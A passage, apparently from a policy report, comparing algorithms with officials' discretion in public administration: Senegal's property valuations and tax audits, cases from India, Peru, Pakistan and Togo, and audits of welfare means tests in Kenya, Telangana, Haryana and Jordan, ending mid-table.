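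The payment came last, and the system tracked it only until it reached the bank or post office. Workers said they were still paid late or paid less than they were owed, and they could not tell which office was responsible. A paying agent can use this to keep part of a wage, although the Smartcards trial found little sign that its village agents did so.

Private gatekeepers can have power without handling the money, because a person who is missing from a system needs somebody to put her back. The fee that someone demanded from Laxman Parhaiya to link his Aadhaar number was a small example. The Wire's *NMMS Didn't End Corruption in MGNREGA*, a 2026 article by two researchers at LibTech India, describes a larger one. Early versions of the employment scheme's attendance app let supervisors upload a picture of a field or some trees. Later versions checked workers' faces and sometimes failed to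 recognize people who were at the worksite. In one village, about 150 workers lost their attendance this way. When they asked local officials to correct it, the officials demanded a lump sum.

Before the app, a supervisor could charge for adding a false name, whereas the officials in this village found that they could charge for restoring a real one. The new charge is worse for workers, who have already done the work and have little choice but to pay. The article covers a single village and was written by longtime critics of the app, so it cannot show how common such demands are. It also reports that the app still accepted attendance for some absent people. If so, supervisors kept some of their old discretion while other officials gained a new kind.

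The government could learn more from its own data, as the researchers did in Madagascar. If the system logs every correction, an auditor could compare how often offices using the same version of the app restore lost attendance, and how long workers wait. An office that corrects far fewer errors than its neighbors, or corrects them for only some villages, would be a good place to start asking workers what they had paid.

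## Field experiments that set rules and algorithms against officials

Most of the systems described so far record what people decided or apply a written rule. A formula can also estimate things that no rule settles, such as how much rent a house would bring in or which firm is hiding income. Senegal's tax administration let researchers compare formulas with officials in two experiments. Formulas valued property in Dakar, the capital, much more accurately than officials did, but inspectors were better than a formula at choosing which firms to audit.

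### Property values in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe a yearly tax of 8.6 percent of the rent their property earns or could earn, with a lower rate on part of the value of a home they live in. The administration has almost no records of rents. Most rental agreements are informal, families often inherit houses without paperwork, and the city lacks a proper address system. Officials used to visit a property and write down a figure, but they managed only about a dozen a year, according to Knebelmann's *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity*.

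Between 2021 and 2023 the administration carried out a digital property census, which Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) used in *Discretion versus algorithms* to test two formulas against officials' judgment. The census covered more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighborhoods, which a lottery divided into two groups of 47. In one group, officials asked owners or tenants about the rent, and used their own judgment if nobody was available or the answer seemed unrealistic. In the other, officials recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and software calculated a value the officials could not see. For this group, the researchers also calculated values with a simpler formula that used only the building's location and size, and no data entered by the officials.

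To test the accuracy of the officials and the formulas, the researchers hired licensed real estate assessors to value 4,916 properties. The assessors charge ten times a field official's daily fee, so the government could not afford to send them everywhere. The researchers used the assessors' valuations to build the formulas, and compared the officials and the formulas on 2,289 properties in the census neighborhoods.

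Officials' valuations missed the assessors' figures by an average of about 8.5 million CFA francs a year, or roughly 15,000 dollars. The formula that used officials' inputs reduced this error by 45 percent, and the simpler formula reduced it by 56 percent. Officials mostly erred by setting values too low, especially for expensive properties. For a house in the top fifth that could earn 10 million francs a year, an official would typically record 2.3 million, which at the full rate would reduce the owner's bill from 860,000 francs to about 198,000.

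| Typical tax as a share of true rental value | Cheapest fifth of properties | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgment | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' inputs | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula with location and size only | 5.4% | 6.6% |

When officials used their own judgment, owners of cheap houses paid a higher rate than owners of mansions, and an owner's bill depended heavily on which official visited. Differences between officials explained 34 percent of the variation in errors under this method, but only 9 percent when officials just recorded house features for the formula. We would expect this drop if the formula took discretion away from officials in the field.

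The simpler formula did better even though it used less information. The fuller formula was slightly more accurate when assessors recorded the features, but officials made mistakes recording the same features, particularly the type of cladding, which had six options and took some expertise to identify. So even filling in a form could noticeably change people's tax bills.

The comparison may favor the formulas, because the researchers used assessors' values both to build them and to judge them. Knebelmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on properties not used to build the formulas, and the results barely changed. A harder problem is that the assessors saw the properties only from outside, so an official who learned the real rent from a tenant could be right and still be counted as wrong. But the assessors' values correlated fairly well (0.74) with the rents recorded for fully rented properties,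 and they would have to be very inaccurate to explain why officials put expensive houses at a quarter of their value.

### Ignorance and collusion

An official who undervalues a mansion may have taken a bribe from its owner, or he may not know what it is worth. To find out which was more common, the researchers showed 166 officials a photograph of an expensive property, named its neighborhood, and asked what it would rent for. Nobody could gain from a low answer, yet on average the officials estimated 31 percent of the true rent. Their typical answer implied a tax rate of 1.8 percent, almost the same as the 1.7 percent in the census.

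Officials undervalued expensive properties by about as much when they had not met the owner as when they had, which also suggests that bribery was not the main cause. Only 1 percent of owners said anyone had asked them for a bribe at any stage of the tax process, and 7 percent thought informal payments were common. By comparison, an earlier study that Knebelmann and colleagues cite found that 76 percent of households in Punjab, Pakistan, thought tax collectors asked for bribes.

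Some officials may still have made deals with owners, but ignorance explains the overall pattern well enough. The officials valued houses as if size mattered less than it does. Doubling a building's area while keeping everything else the same raises the rent by about 43 percent in the assessors' valuations (a factor of 2<sup>0.52</sup>), but by only 28 percent in the officials' (a factor of 2<sup>0.36</sup>). Most of the officials could never have afforded such houses, and those who rented their own homes paid, on average, rent in the bottom 5 percent of the market.

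This result may not apply to other tax officials. The people who valued these properties were temporary employees who collected no money, and a different agency delivered the bills, so they had less to offer in exchange for a bribe than a permanent tax collector. They did favor some owners, though apparently out of sympathy. Officials told that the owner in the photograph had retired valued the property 31 percent lower than those told he had a job, and 42 percent of officials disagreed that it was fair to tax a retired owner at all. In the researchers' surveys, retired owners were no poorer than other owners.

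The officials knew so little about expensive houses that they would have done worse than the formula even if nobody had offered them bribes. The researchers found no easy remedy. A fact sheet on property values in Dakar did not improve officials' answers, and they did not get better as they visited more properties. The administration would have had to drop the worst 77 of 197 officials before the rest did about as well as the formula that used their inputs.

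### The cheapest homes

Officials valued cheap properties more accurately than the formulas did. In the cheapest fifth, their typical valuation was 83 percent of the assessors' figure, while both formulas overvalued these properties by almost a quarter. The simpler formula gives a house without running water much the same value as a sound house of the same size next door, so it tends to overvalue the worst houses and undervalue the best ones. An official can look inside or ask the tenant about the rent. Officials' valuations of cheap properties were more accurate when they had met the owner or when the property was rented, but this did not help with expensive ones.

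Even among low-value properties, officials made larger errors on average than the formulas, but they were less likely to overtax someone who owned very little. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing these owners could send officials to the properties that the formula places in the bottom fifth and use the simpler formula everywhere else. The formula would miss 17 percent of the properties that belong in the bottom fifth, and their owners would probably pay too much. But officials would have discretion only where the tax is small, so owners would have little reason to bribe them.

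The formula changed what people owed much more than what they paid. Total tax bills came to 8 billion francs under officials' judgment and 13.8 billion under the simpler formula, but payments were only 15 percent higher. Only about a quarter of owners paid anything. The treasury still had to collect the money after the formula replaced officials in setting the bills.

Owners do not seem to mind the formula. About half thought it was the better method for the region, though only 44.5 percent wanted it for their own property. Support was strongest among owners of the most expensive houses, even though they had the most to lose. Many owners seem to have assumed that their preferred method would give them the lowest bill, so some of these wealthier owners may change their minds when they receive their bills. Owners were about as willing to pay a hypothetical bill set by a formula as one of the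 same size set by an official.

### Choosing which firms to audit

Tax inspectors in Senegal used to choose which firms to audit. They avoided small firms and recently audited ones, but otherwise followed no fixed rule. This discretion let them use what they knew about a firm, but Bachas (2018) pointed out in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that it also left room for misjudgment, bias and corruption.

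Starting with the 2018 program, the administration used a risk score to select some of its audits (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues 2022, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*). It used the score to select half of the full audits, which teams of inspectors carry out at a firm's premises. For desk audits, which individual inspectors do from their offices, each inspector chose 45 percent of her own cases, and the administration selected another 45 percent by risk score and the remaining 10 percent by lottery.

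The score compared a firm's tax return with what others had reported about it. If a firm declared sales of 40 million francs but customs records showed imports worth 100 million, its score would rise. The score would also rise if the firm's figures were unusual compared with those of similar firms. The researchers added up these signs with a simple formula that inspectors could follow. They did not use machine learning, partly because the administration had few records of past audits to train a model on.

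Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, found that inspectors selected audits considerably better than an algorithm did. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's selections than their own. The algorithm's audits also detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The size of the gap in evasion is uncertain. In an earlier version of the same paper, Bachas and colleagues put it at 89 percent, with an 18-point gap in audits carried out. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the current analysis for the World Bank in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* and reproduced every table and figure in the main text, so the current figures do follow from the data and code. Rerunning the code can't settle which version measured evasion better, but none of the versions found that the algorithm beat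 the inspectors.

It is not surprising that corruption stayed the same, because inspectors kept their discretion over what happened after a firm was listed. A score that picks the firm takes away part of an inspector's discretion over the list, including her power to spare a friend or add an enemy. But she still decides how hard to look, what to count as a violation and how much to demand. She can negotiate over all of these, or not act on the file at all. The experiment also did not change inspectors' pay or careers, since the law did not allow the researchers to alter their financial incentives.

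This makes it hard to tell whether the score selected the wrong firms or the inspectors did not try. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* calls implementation the main bottleneck in Senegal. Bachas and colleagues put more weight on the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and limited data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that a better formula would not have closed the gap. But any estimate based on completed audits reflects how hard inspectors worked on them. An inspector who picked a firm because she had heard something about it probably also knew where to look, and may have worked harder to prove herself right. Both explanations are probably partly true.

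### Why the results differ

The two experiments involved the same administration, so general differences in culture or state capacity can't explain their different results.

| | Property values in Dakar | Firm audits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to learn from | 4,916 valuations by licensed assessors | Few past audit results, and none for firms nobody had audited |
| What the formula had to estimate | Rent, which depends largely on size and neighborhood | Income that firms were trying to hide |
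| Officials it competed with | Temporary staff with four days of training | Highly skilled tax inspectors |
| What people had to do with the result | Send the owner a bill | Spend weeks or months investigating a firm they had not chosen |

Knebelmann and colleagues stress the first of these differences. An assessor can value any house, including one that no official has visited. But nobody knows how much tax a firm has evaded until someone audits it, and even then the auditor may miss a good deal. Past audits are also a poor guide to other firms. Suppose inspectors have audited only construction companies and found evasion in most of them. A model trained on those audits would have no data on pharmacies, which may evade just as much.

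Data quality also affects how difficult the task is. Satellite images show every building in Dakar, and neighborhood and size explain most of the differences in rent. The tax administration had information from customs, government payments or trading partners for only about 28 percent of taxpayers. In the 2022 version of the audit study, among firms with such information, audits selected by the risk score were more likely to uncover evasion than those selected by inspectors. Among firms without it, they were less likely to. The later versions revised the main estimates, so this comparison is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because the score for a firm that appears in no other database is based almost entirely on a tax return that may be false.

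Some information is also easier to manipulate than other information. An owner in Dakar would have to knock down part of his house to lower the value that the simpler formula gives it, but a firm that works out how the risk score treats imports can buy them through a cousin's company. The risk formula was simple enough for inspectors to follow, so firms could learn it too.

The officials' skill matters too, although neither experiment tested it separately. Senegal might get different results from a property census staffed by experienced assessors, but it would not need the formula if it could afford them. For audits, the government already had capable people. A government considering a formula should therefore ask how good its officials are at the particular task, because "low capacity" is too broad a description to show whether a formula would help.

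### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat and case managers in Peru

Other experiments support the idea that experienced officials can know useful things that a rule leaves out. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to roughly double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The factories complied with pollution standards only slightly more than before.

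The extra visits probably did little because the regulator had already been visiting the worst polluters. The random inspections found fewer extreme violations than those officials chose. When officials could choose, half of the factories got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

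A lottery uses no information, so the Gujarat experiment does not show that officials would beat a good algorithm. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A formula using data from working smokestack sensors might do better than the inspectors. Without such data, taking away the inspectors' choice of which factories to inspect would have wasted what they knew.

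In Peru, officials' knowledge of their colleagues mattered. The national environmental enforcement agency must finish each case against a polluting company by a legal deadline. Managers used to decide which analyst got which case. In 2023 the agency tried software that matched cases to each analyst's available time and gave priority to cases at risk of expiring. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts to the software's lists or the managers' lists and followed 1,405 cases handled by 95 analysts.

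Analysts finished about 40 percent of cases on time under the managers, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower with the software's lists. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The software could not do this well, because the agency had no data on who wrote clearly or worked reliably under pressure. The software had no data on 34 of the 104 analysts in the plan, because the agency had not yet hired them when it ran the software. The software also spread the work more evenly, which may have reduced output by itself, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

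The agency also had the software suggest completion dates for randomly chosen cases. This raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. Computers may therefore help more when they remind people of deadlines than when they take over decisions that depend on knowing the staff. Similarly, officials in the Punjab procurement experiment got better prices when they had more autonomy. But managers in Peru had little to gain from giving a case to the wrong analyst. A manager who could take a bribe to send a mining company's case to a lenient analyst would have a reason to misuse the same discretion, as the IT staff at Madagascar's main port apparently did. Fines and appeals were no different under the software, so there is no sign that the Peruvian managers were doing this.

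### Audits in Pakistan

Unlike Senegal, Pakistan chose whom to audit entirely at random in some years. Random audits reveal evasion among ordinary taxpayers as well as suspicious ones, so a model trained on them is not limited to the kinds of people officials already suspected. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) trained several models on those years, using the full set of Pakistani income tax returns. They then applied the models to years when the government had targeted some or all of its audits.

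The models estimate how much auditing each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would change his tax payments in later years, and what it would cost the administration. Suppose auditing a trader would recover 100,000 rupees and cost 60,000, but would also lead him to pay 90,000 less in later years. The audit would look profitable to the auditor but lose the government 50,000 rupees. Lacoste and Farooq calculate that the average audit in the real program lost almost 173,000 rupees, about 1,700 dollars. They expect their best selection to bring in 285,000 rupees per audit. They also found that choosing audits by their long-run effect on tax payments works better than choosing those that recover the most money immediately.

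These large gains suggest that an algorithm could have done well in Senegal if the administration had first carried out enough random audits. But Lacoste and Farooq compared the models with past decisions and did not send anybody to audit the firms the models picked. Their figure for the models holds only if inspectors would carry out these audits as well as the random ones, and in Senegal inspectors often did not carry out the algorithm's audits.

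One Indian state had a similar problem, according to the International Growth Centre. Machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms", which sell fake invoices so that other businesses can claim deductions, but tax collections did not rise significantly. The audit teams were short of resources, and the signs the model detected were not always violations that officials could legally act on.

A formula is easier to use when the follow-up is short and someone can see whether it happened. The International Growth Centre reports that a risk algorithm for customs inspections in Paraguay would raise the share of inspections that find fraud from 18 to 73 percent, while cutting the number of full inspections by about 70 percent. For every 100 inspections under the old system, officials would do about 30 and find fraud in about 22 shipments instead of 18. Opening a container takes far less work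 than auditing a firm for months, so an inspector has less reason to avoid it, though he might still take money to overlook what is inside.

### Cash aid in Togo

Sometimes the alternative to an algorithm is another crude rule, because the government has no officials who could judge each case in time. When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no complete register of who they were. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how researchers helped the government identify them using mobile phone records. The researchers surveyed a sample of phone users to learn how poor they were, trained a model to estimate poverty from phone use, and applied it to other subscribers. The government then sent money to the phones of the people the model classed as poorest.

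The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with the government's other options that year, which would have given the money to everyone in selected places. It would have made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors than methods based on a full register of households, which Togo lacked but might have built with several years to prepare. Knebelmann and colleagues note that the Togo study could not examine in depth why the officials' alternative performed badly, so it provides less evidence about officials' judgment than the Dakar experiment does.

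The model also could not help people who did not use a phone, and they may have been among the poorest. Someone in the village could have pointed them out, but could also have left them off the list because of an old quarrel. Many governments instead use proxy means tests, which require somebody to visit the household.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken and colleagues, 2023) found another limit to phone data, using a randomized trial of the same cash payments in Togo. In surveys, people who received the money reported better food security and mental health, but a model using their phone records did not detect these improvements. Phone data may be good enough to separate richer from poorer people across a country but too crude to show when a family's situation changes. If a government kept using the same data to decide who gets aid, it might keep paying people who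 no longer needed aid and miss those who had just lost their income.

### Who controls the formula

The Dakar formula took discretion away from the officials who visit properties, but it could give discretion to whoever maintains it. Each neighborhood has its own number in the formula, which raises or lowers every property value there. The neighborhoods in the study had an average of 419 properties. A corrupt field official could lower tax bills one house at a time, but someone with access to the software could lower them for a wealthy neighborhood by changing one number. The owners would have no reason to complain and might not know why their bills were so low. The assessors could also sell low valuations, which would affect every similar house once the formula was fitted to those valuations.

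The experiment provides no evidence that anyone did this, but it could hardly have detected it, because the researchers helped build the system and were watching the results. The administration has since begun extending formula-based valuation to the rest of the country, and its own staff will presumably have to run it without such close monitoring.

In Pakistan, analysts would also have to choose the formula's goal. A score designed to recover the most money this year would select different taxpayers for audit than one designed to improve compliance over the next ten years. Neither choice is corrupt, but few people outside the tax administration would know that anyone had made the choice.

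A government could check the Dakar formula fairly cheaply by having different assessors value a few hundred randomly chosen properties every year. If the official values in one neighborhood fell well below the assessors' values, someone should check who had changed the formula's settings. Owners also need a way to correct the formula's values, because it doesn't account for the inside of their house. In 2020 Spain's Supreme Court allowed individual inspections to override property values set by formula. In Dakar, complaints, appeals and visits to the tax office were rare, at about 4 percent of properties. The rate was slightly higher under the formula, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the larger bills. An appeals officer who can lower a value would have some of the discretion that the formula took from the field staff, so the administration would need to compare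 her decisions with the assessors' values too.

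## Audits of welfare algorithms in operation

In Dakar, researchers could check a formula for valuing houses because licensed assessors had valued some of the same houses. Governments that use formulas to decide who gets welfare rarely pay for such a check. Journalists and human rights groups have instead rebuilt the formulas from survey data or interviewed people who were denied welfare. The most detailed of these audits covers Kenya, where a formula sets the price of health insurance for people without a salary. The formula appears to charge many poor families too much, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because of choices officials made.

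### How a proxy means test works

Proxy means tests estimate a household's income or consumption from its visible traits. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, World Bank economists developed them in the 1990s to target aid where few people had payslips or tax returns. Analysts start with a survey of several thousand households that records their consumption, roofs, toilets, schooling and possessions. They then run a regression to find the weights for these traits that best predict consumption. To assess a new household, software multiplies each of its traits by that trait's weight and adds up the results. The government can give aid to every household below a cut-off or, as in Kenya, charge each household a percentage of its estimated income.

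Visible traits explain only part of the difference between rich and poor, so the estimates bunch around the average. In the simple linear case, the average prediction for households with true income y is

m + R²(y − m)

where m is the mean income and R² is the share of the variation in income that the traits explain. Suppose the mean is 20,000 shillings a month and R² is 0.5. A family that earns 5,000 is 15,000 below the mean, but the formula on average puts it only 7,500 below, at 12,500.

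This is because fitting a regression leaves its predictions uncorrelated with its errors, so the covariance of predicted and true income equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing that variance by the variance of true income gives the slope of the line that relates the average prediction to true income, and this ratio is R² by definition.

Kenya charges 2.75 percent of estimated income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month.

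| True monthly income | Average prediction | Premium if the estimate were exact | Premium at the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12,500 | 300 (the minimum) | 344 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 550 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 2,750 | 1,650 |

The minimum hurts the average family earning 5,000 more than the formula does, since 2.75 percent of its income would be only about 138 shillings. But if the figures follow a bell curve and incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000, about one in six families earning 5,000 would get an estimate of 20,000 or more. Those families would owe at least 550 shillings, or 11 percent of their income.

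Kenya's formula predicts the logarithm of consumption per person, so its estimates tend to pull the ratio of a household's consumption to the typical level toward one. Lighthouse Reports' reconstruction has an R² of 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in the countryside. A rural household with a quarter of typical consumption would on average get an estimate of about 53 percent of the typical level (0.25<sup>0.46</sup>), more than twice its actual consumption.

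The weights also go out of date as possessions get cheaper. In April 2026, Fiji's government was replacing a test based on a 2008–09 survey, according to FBC News' *Social Protection ministry revises poverty test* (2026).

Officials can adjust the formula to decide who bears these errors, but not to remove them. If they lower every estimate by a third, fewer poor families will pay too much, but rich families will pay even less and the fund will collect less money. Raising the estimates does the reverse.

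### Rebuilding Kenya's health-insurance formula

Under Kenya's old National Hospital Insurance Fund, employers deducted contributions from salaries. Informal workers could join for a flat 500 shillings a month, but most did not. About a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover by 2023, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). The Social Health Authority replaced the fund in October 2024, and the law now requires everyone to register. About 83 percent of workers are in the informal economy, so the government needed a way to estimate their incomes.

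In May 2026, Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian published an audit of the result. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) reports that their reporters asked the Authority for the formula's details, got no answer and complained to the Ombudsman. In November 2025 the Authority gave them the list of 43 variables and confirmed that the formula came from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, but it did not disclose the weights.

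The reporters obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau and calculated their own weights. They split the households into urban and rural groups, fitted a regression to 80 percent of each group, and used it to predict the consumption of the remaining 20 percent. They could then compare each prediction with the household's actual consumption.

Among the poorest households, the rebuilt formula overestimated consumption for 80 percent and got it right for 16 percent. Among the richest, it underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent. It also placed 39 percent of the households in the poorest two-fifths above that group, so a subsidy that relied on the formula would miss them. A lottery would have misplaced 60 percent, so the traits the formula uses do help identify poor households.

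The errors fall most heavily on poor people whose data make them look better off. An elderly farmer and his wife surveyed in Murang'a County sometimes skipped meals. The formula would charge them more than 2.5 times what it should because they had a covered toilet and a radio, and he had completed a year of vocational school. A young farmhand in Meru County ate less than she wanted to, but the formula put her income at nearly double the true figure, partly because she had finished high school and had electricity. A village elder would probably have known that both households were poor.

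Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). Its accuracy is also similar to that of a published model based on the same survey, by a researcher who had worked on the government's system. That model is probably the one in Ng'ang'a and Khaoya's *Social protection in Kenya* (2025), which its authors withdrew in May 2026. However, the Authority may have adjusted its own version in ways it has not disclosed. The reporters also tested the reconstruction on survey households, not actual bills, and people who fill in the form themselves may leave out a radio or a bicycle. Survey data also contain mistakes. If a family forgot to mention some purchases, it would look poorer than it was, and the formula would seem to have overestimated its means. Such mistakes probably exaggerate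 the errors for the poorest and richest households somewhat, but the overall pattern is hard to doubt because any regression of this kind shrinks its estimates toward the average.

### Warnings before the launch

The government knew about the problem. The Authority had hired IDinsight, the research group that also surveyed Aadhaar users in India, to evaluate the formula. Just before the launch, IDinsight reported that the formula was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey behind the formula contained few very poor households and predated several economic shocks. According to Africa Uncensored's sources, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization also warned that the formula would work poorly for people with irregular earnings, and some health ministry staff resisted it. One insider said the president wanted the reform done in months and that it was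 "bulldozed through".

IDinsight proposed sorting households first into low, middle and high incomes, and then into narrower bands. It added fixed rules, such as placing every household with a retired head in the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. By its own estimate, the changes improved predictions for low-income households by 7 percent. But when the reporters tested the proposals on the 2021 survey, the share of low-income households in the correct band fell from 54 to 47 percent. The fixed rules would also let wealthy retirees, such as a judge who owns a block of flats, pay very little.

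David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government gave priority to assessing rich people correctly, although this meant overcharging more of the poor. He argued that a rich person whose bill is too low "will never own up", whereas a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal. This is reasonable if appeals are easy and the people who hear them can recognize a mistake. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while she was pregnant, appealed through an automated line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason. A single case can't show how often this happens, and the Authority's published reply did not say how many people had appealed or won.

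An engineer who helped build the formula said that the government later asked whether it could have "a higher yield so that people contribute more". Nobody has established whether the engineers made that change. If they had raised every estimate by 10 percent, everyone above the minimum would have owed 10 percent more, and no household could have detected the change from its own bill.

### The Authority's reply

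The Authority replied within days that the old fund had charged people earning 10,000 shillings a month 5 percent of their income and people earning a million 0.17 percent, according to People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions*. This criticism is fair, and a charge based on income is fairer in principle, but the reply does not show that the Authority estimates incomes well.

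The Authority also said that 92 percent of informal households owe premiums of 850 shillings a month or less, according to Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. Of all informal households, 45 percent owe 300 to 500 shillings and 47 percent owe 501 to 850. These figures are consistent with the audit, because a family that should pay 300 but is billed 850 counts among the 92 percent. They also mean that more than half of informal households owe more than the old flat fee of 500 shillings, although that fee was voluntary.

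The Authority's best answer is that it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each. Nairobi Leo quotes it as saying that the tool "takes the lower bound estimate of each household". If so, actual bills are lower than the reconstruction implies, perhaps much lower where the bands are wide. But the documents the Authority gave the reporters in November 2025 describe a plain regression. The Authority also said, according to Nairobi Leo, that some of the criticism concerned parts of the model still under development. People outside the Authority therefore cannot tell which version calculates premiums.

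Some of the criticism is also exaggerated. A volunteer whom Africa Uncensored calls Grace says most of the people she helps with the form in Nairobi get a monthly premium of 650 shillings. Africa Uncensored says this is 10 percent or more of income for people below the poverty line. But it seems to have compared a household's premium with the poverty line for one adult, which was 7,193 shillings a month in towns. For a family of four at the poverty line, 650 shillings would be nearer 3 percent, roughly what the law intends. Someone living alone at that line would pay 9 percent.

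The government has kept the formula. In July 2026, President William Ruto dropped a separate means test for university funding, saying it had nearly closed most universities. A senator then asked him to drop the health scheme too, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). In November, Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million people had registered, but registration does not guarantee active cover, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). By the end of March, the scheme had 16.8 million principal members, including 12.6 million informal workers, but only 4.78 million active contributors.

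Most of those contributors probably have salaries. Mwananchi's *Only 3.5 million salaried Kenyans carry SHA's financial burden* gives an earlier count of paying formal workers. If that number had not changed much, only about one in ten informal members was paying by March 2026. High premiums may be only part of the reason, because the regulations also require informal workers to pay for a whole year in advance. A premium of 650 shillings a month therefore means paying 7,800 at once, although the Authority now offers instalments. As with the property tax in Dakar, using a formula to set what people owe does not ensure that they pay it.

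### Who controls the Kenyan formula

Kenya Gazette's *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (2024) makes the health minister responsible for developing the means test with the minister for social protection. The Authority collects the data and periodically reviews households' assessments. The government published the formula in the same document in March 2024, but described the traits only in general terms, such as housing and household composition. Consultants did much of the technical work, and Africa Uncensored reports that the Authority's staff and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telephone company, were responsible for putting IDinsight's version into operation.

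This discretion is new for most informal workers, whose fee used to be a flat 500 shillings that nobody could vary between households. The people who set the formula's weights can now change what millions of families owe. The same formula also identifies families too poor to pay, whose premiums the government is supposed to cover. If it overestimates a family's income, the family can lose its subsidy as well as get a higher bill.

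Volunteers like Grace also gain a little influence. In a hypothetical rural family that Africa Uncensored ran through its rebuilt formula, owning a phone raised estimated income by 2,970 shillings and owning a radio raised it by 1,234. A volunteer might advise the family to leave out both, from kindness or for a tip, which would save it about 116 shillings a month. The Authority says it tries to prevent this by filling in answers from government databases, but few databases record radio ownership.

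### Telangana and Haryana: matching the wrong records

Some welfare systems look for signs of wealth instead of estimating income. Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana has used since about 2016, searches government databases for signs that a family is too well off for subsidized food, such as owning a car. The software compares names, addresses and other details on ration cards with those in the vehicle register, and treats records that are similar enough as belonging to the same person. Accepting weaker matches exposes more hidden wealth, but also links more poor people to cars they don't own.

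In January 2024, Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi described one such mistake in Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana*. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her ration card because the system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019.

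In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards by visiting households. Al Jazeera reported that officials had since processed 205,734 requests for a review and found 15,471 families (7.5 percent) eligible. This result does not support the idea that most of the cancelled cards belonged to eligible families. However, some of the other cancellations may also have been wrong, because many families never asked for a review and the officials who rejected requests worked for the same government.

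Posidex, a private company, supplied the matching software, and the state refused to release its source code. Amnesty International reported in an April 2024 technical study that it had tried to audit the system but could not get the access it needed. Someone chose how similar two names had to be before a family lost its food assistance, but neither the family nor an outside auditor could find out the threshold.

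The northern state of Haryana gives each family an identity number that links its members' records across welfare programs. The same three reporters found that this system had listed living pensioners as dead. In September 2022 Dhuli Chand, who was 102, dressed as a bridegroom and led a procession through the city of Rohtak to prove that he was alive. The state government later acknowledged that it had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions based on the family data, and that 44,050 of the people affected turned out to be eligible.

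That is an error rate of 70 percent, far higher than in the Telangana reviews, though the state may have rechecked the pensions more thoroughly. Checking whether someone is alive should also be much easier than checking whether he is poor. A clerk could have quickly settled the matter by visiting Dhuli Chand, but the state stopped the payments first and left pensioners to prove the mistake. In early 2025 the Punjab and Haryana High Court told the state to ensure that people could get essential services without a family number. The order helps people who lack a number, but it does not correct wrong entries for pensioners who have one.

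### Jordan's ranking of poor families

Jordan's National Aid Fund ranks families that apply for cash payments and pays the poorest until the money runs out. In *Automated Neglect*, Human Rights Watch (2023) investigated the program, which the World Bank helps finance. The Fund first excluded families that failed certain tests, including any with a car less than five years old. It then scored the rest on 57 indicators, such as household size and their use of electricity and water.

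A family may use more electricity because it is wealthy or because it lives in a badly insulated house with old appliances. People told Human Rights Watch that they needed a car to fetch water or firewood. Applicants also had to fit irregular earnings and debts into an online form, though the Fund checked their answers against government records and visited homes. Human Rights Watch relied mainly on interviews, which can show how the ranking fails particular families but not how often.

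Who receives money under a ranking depends on the budget as well as the weights. If the government has money for 100,000 families, the family ranked 100,001st gets nothing, even if the formula assessed it correctly. Officials can then blame the score for a decision the finance ministry made. Lighthouse Reports wrote in its account of the Kenyan audit that an algorithm was still deciding who received Jordan's cash transfers.

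| System | Who set the rules | What people outside could see | Where the data came from | Who could reverse a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Health ministry and its consultants | The formula's form, and the variables after the Ombudsman stepped in, but not the weights | Households, often with a volunteer's help, and government databases | The Authority, on appeal |
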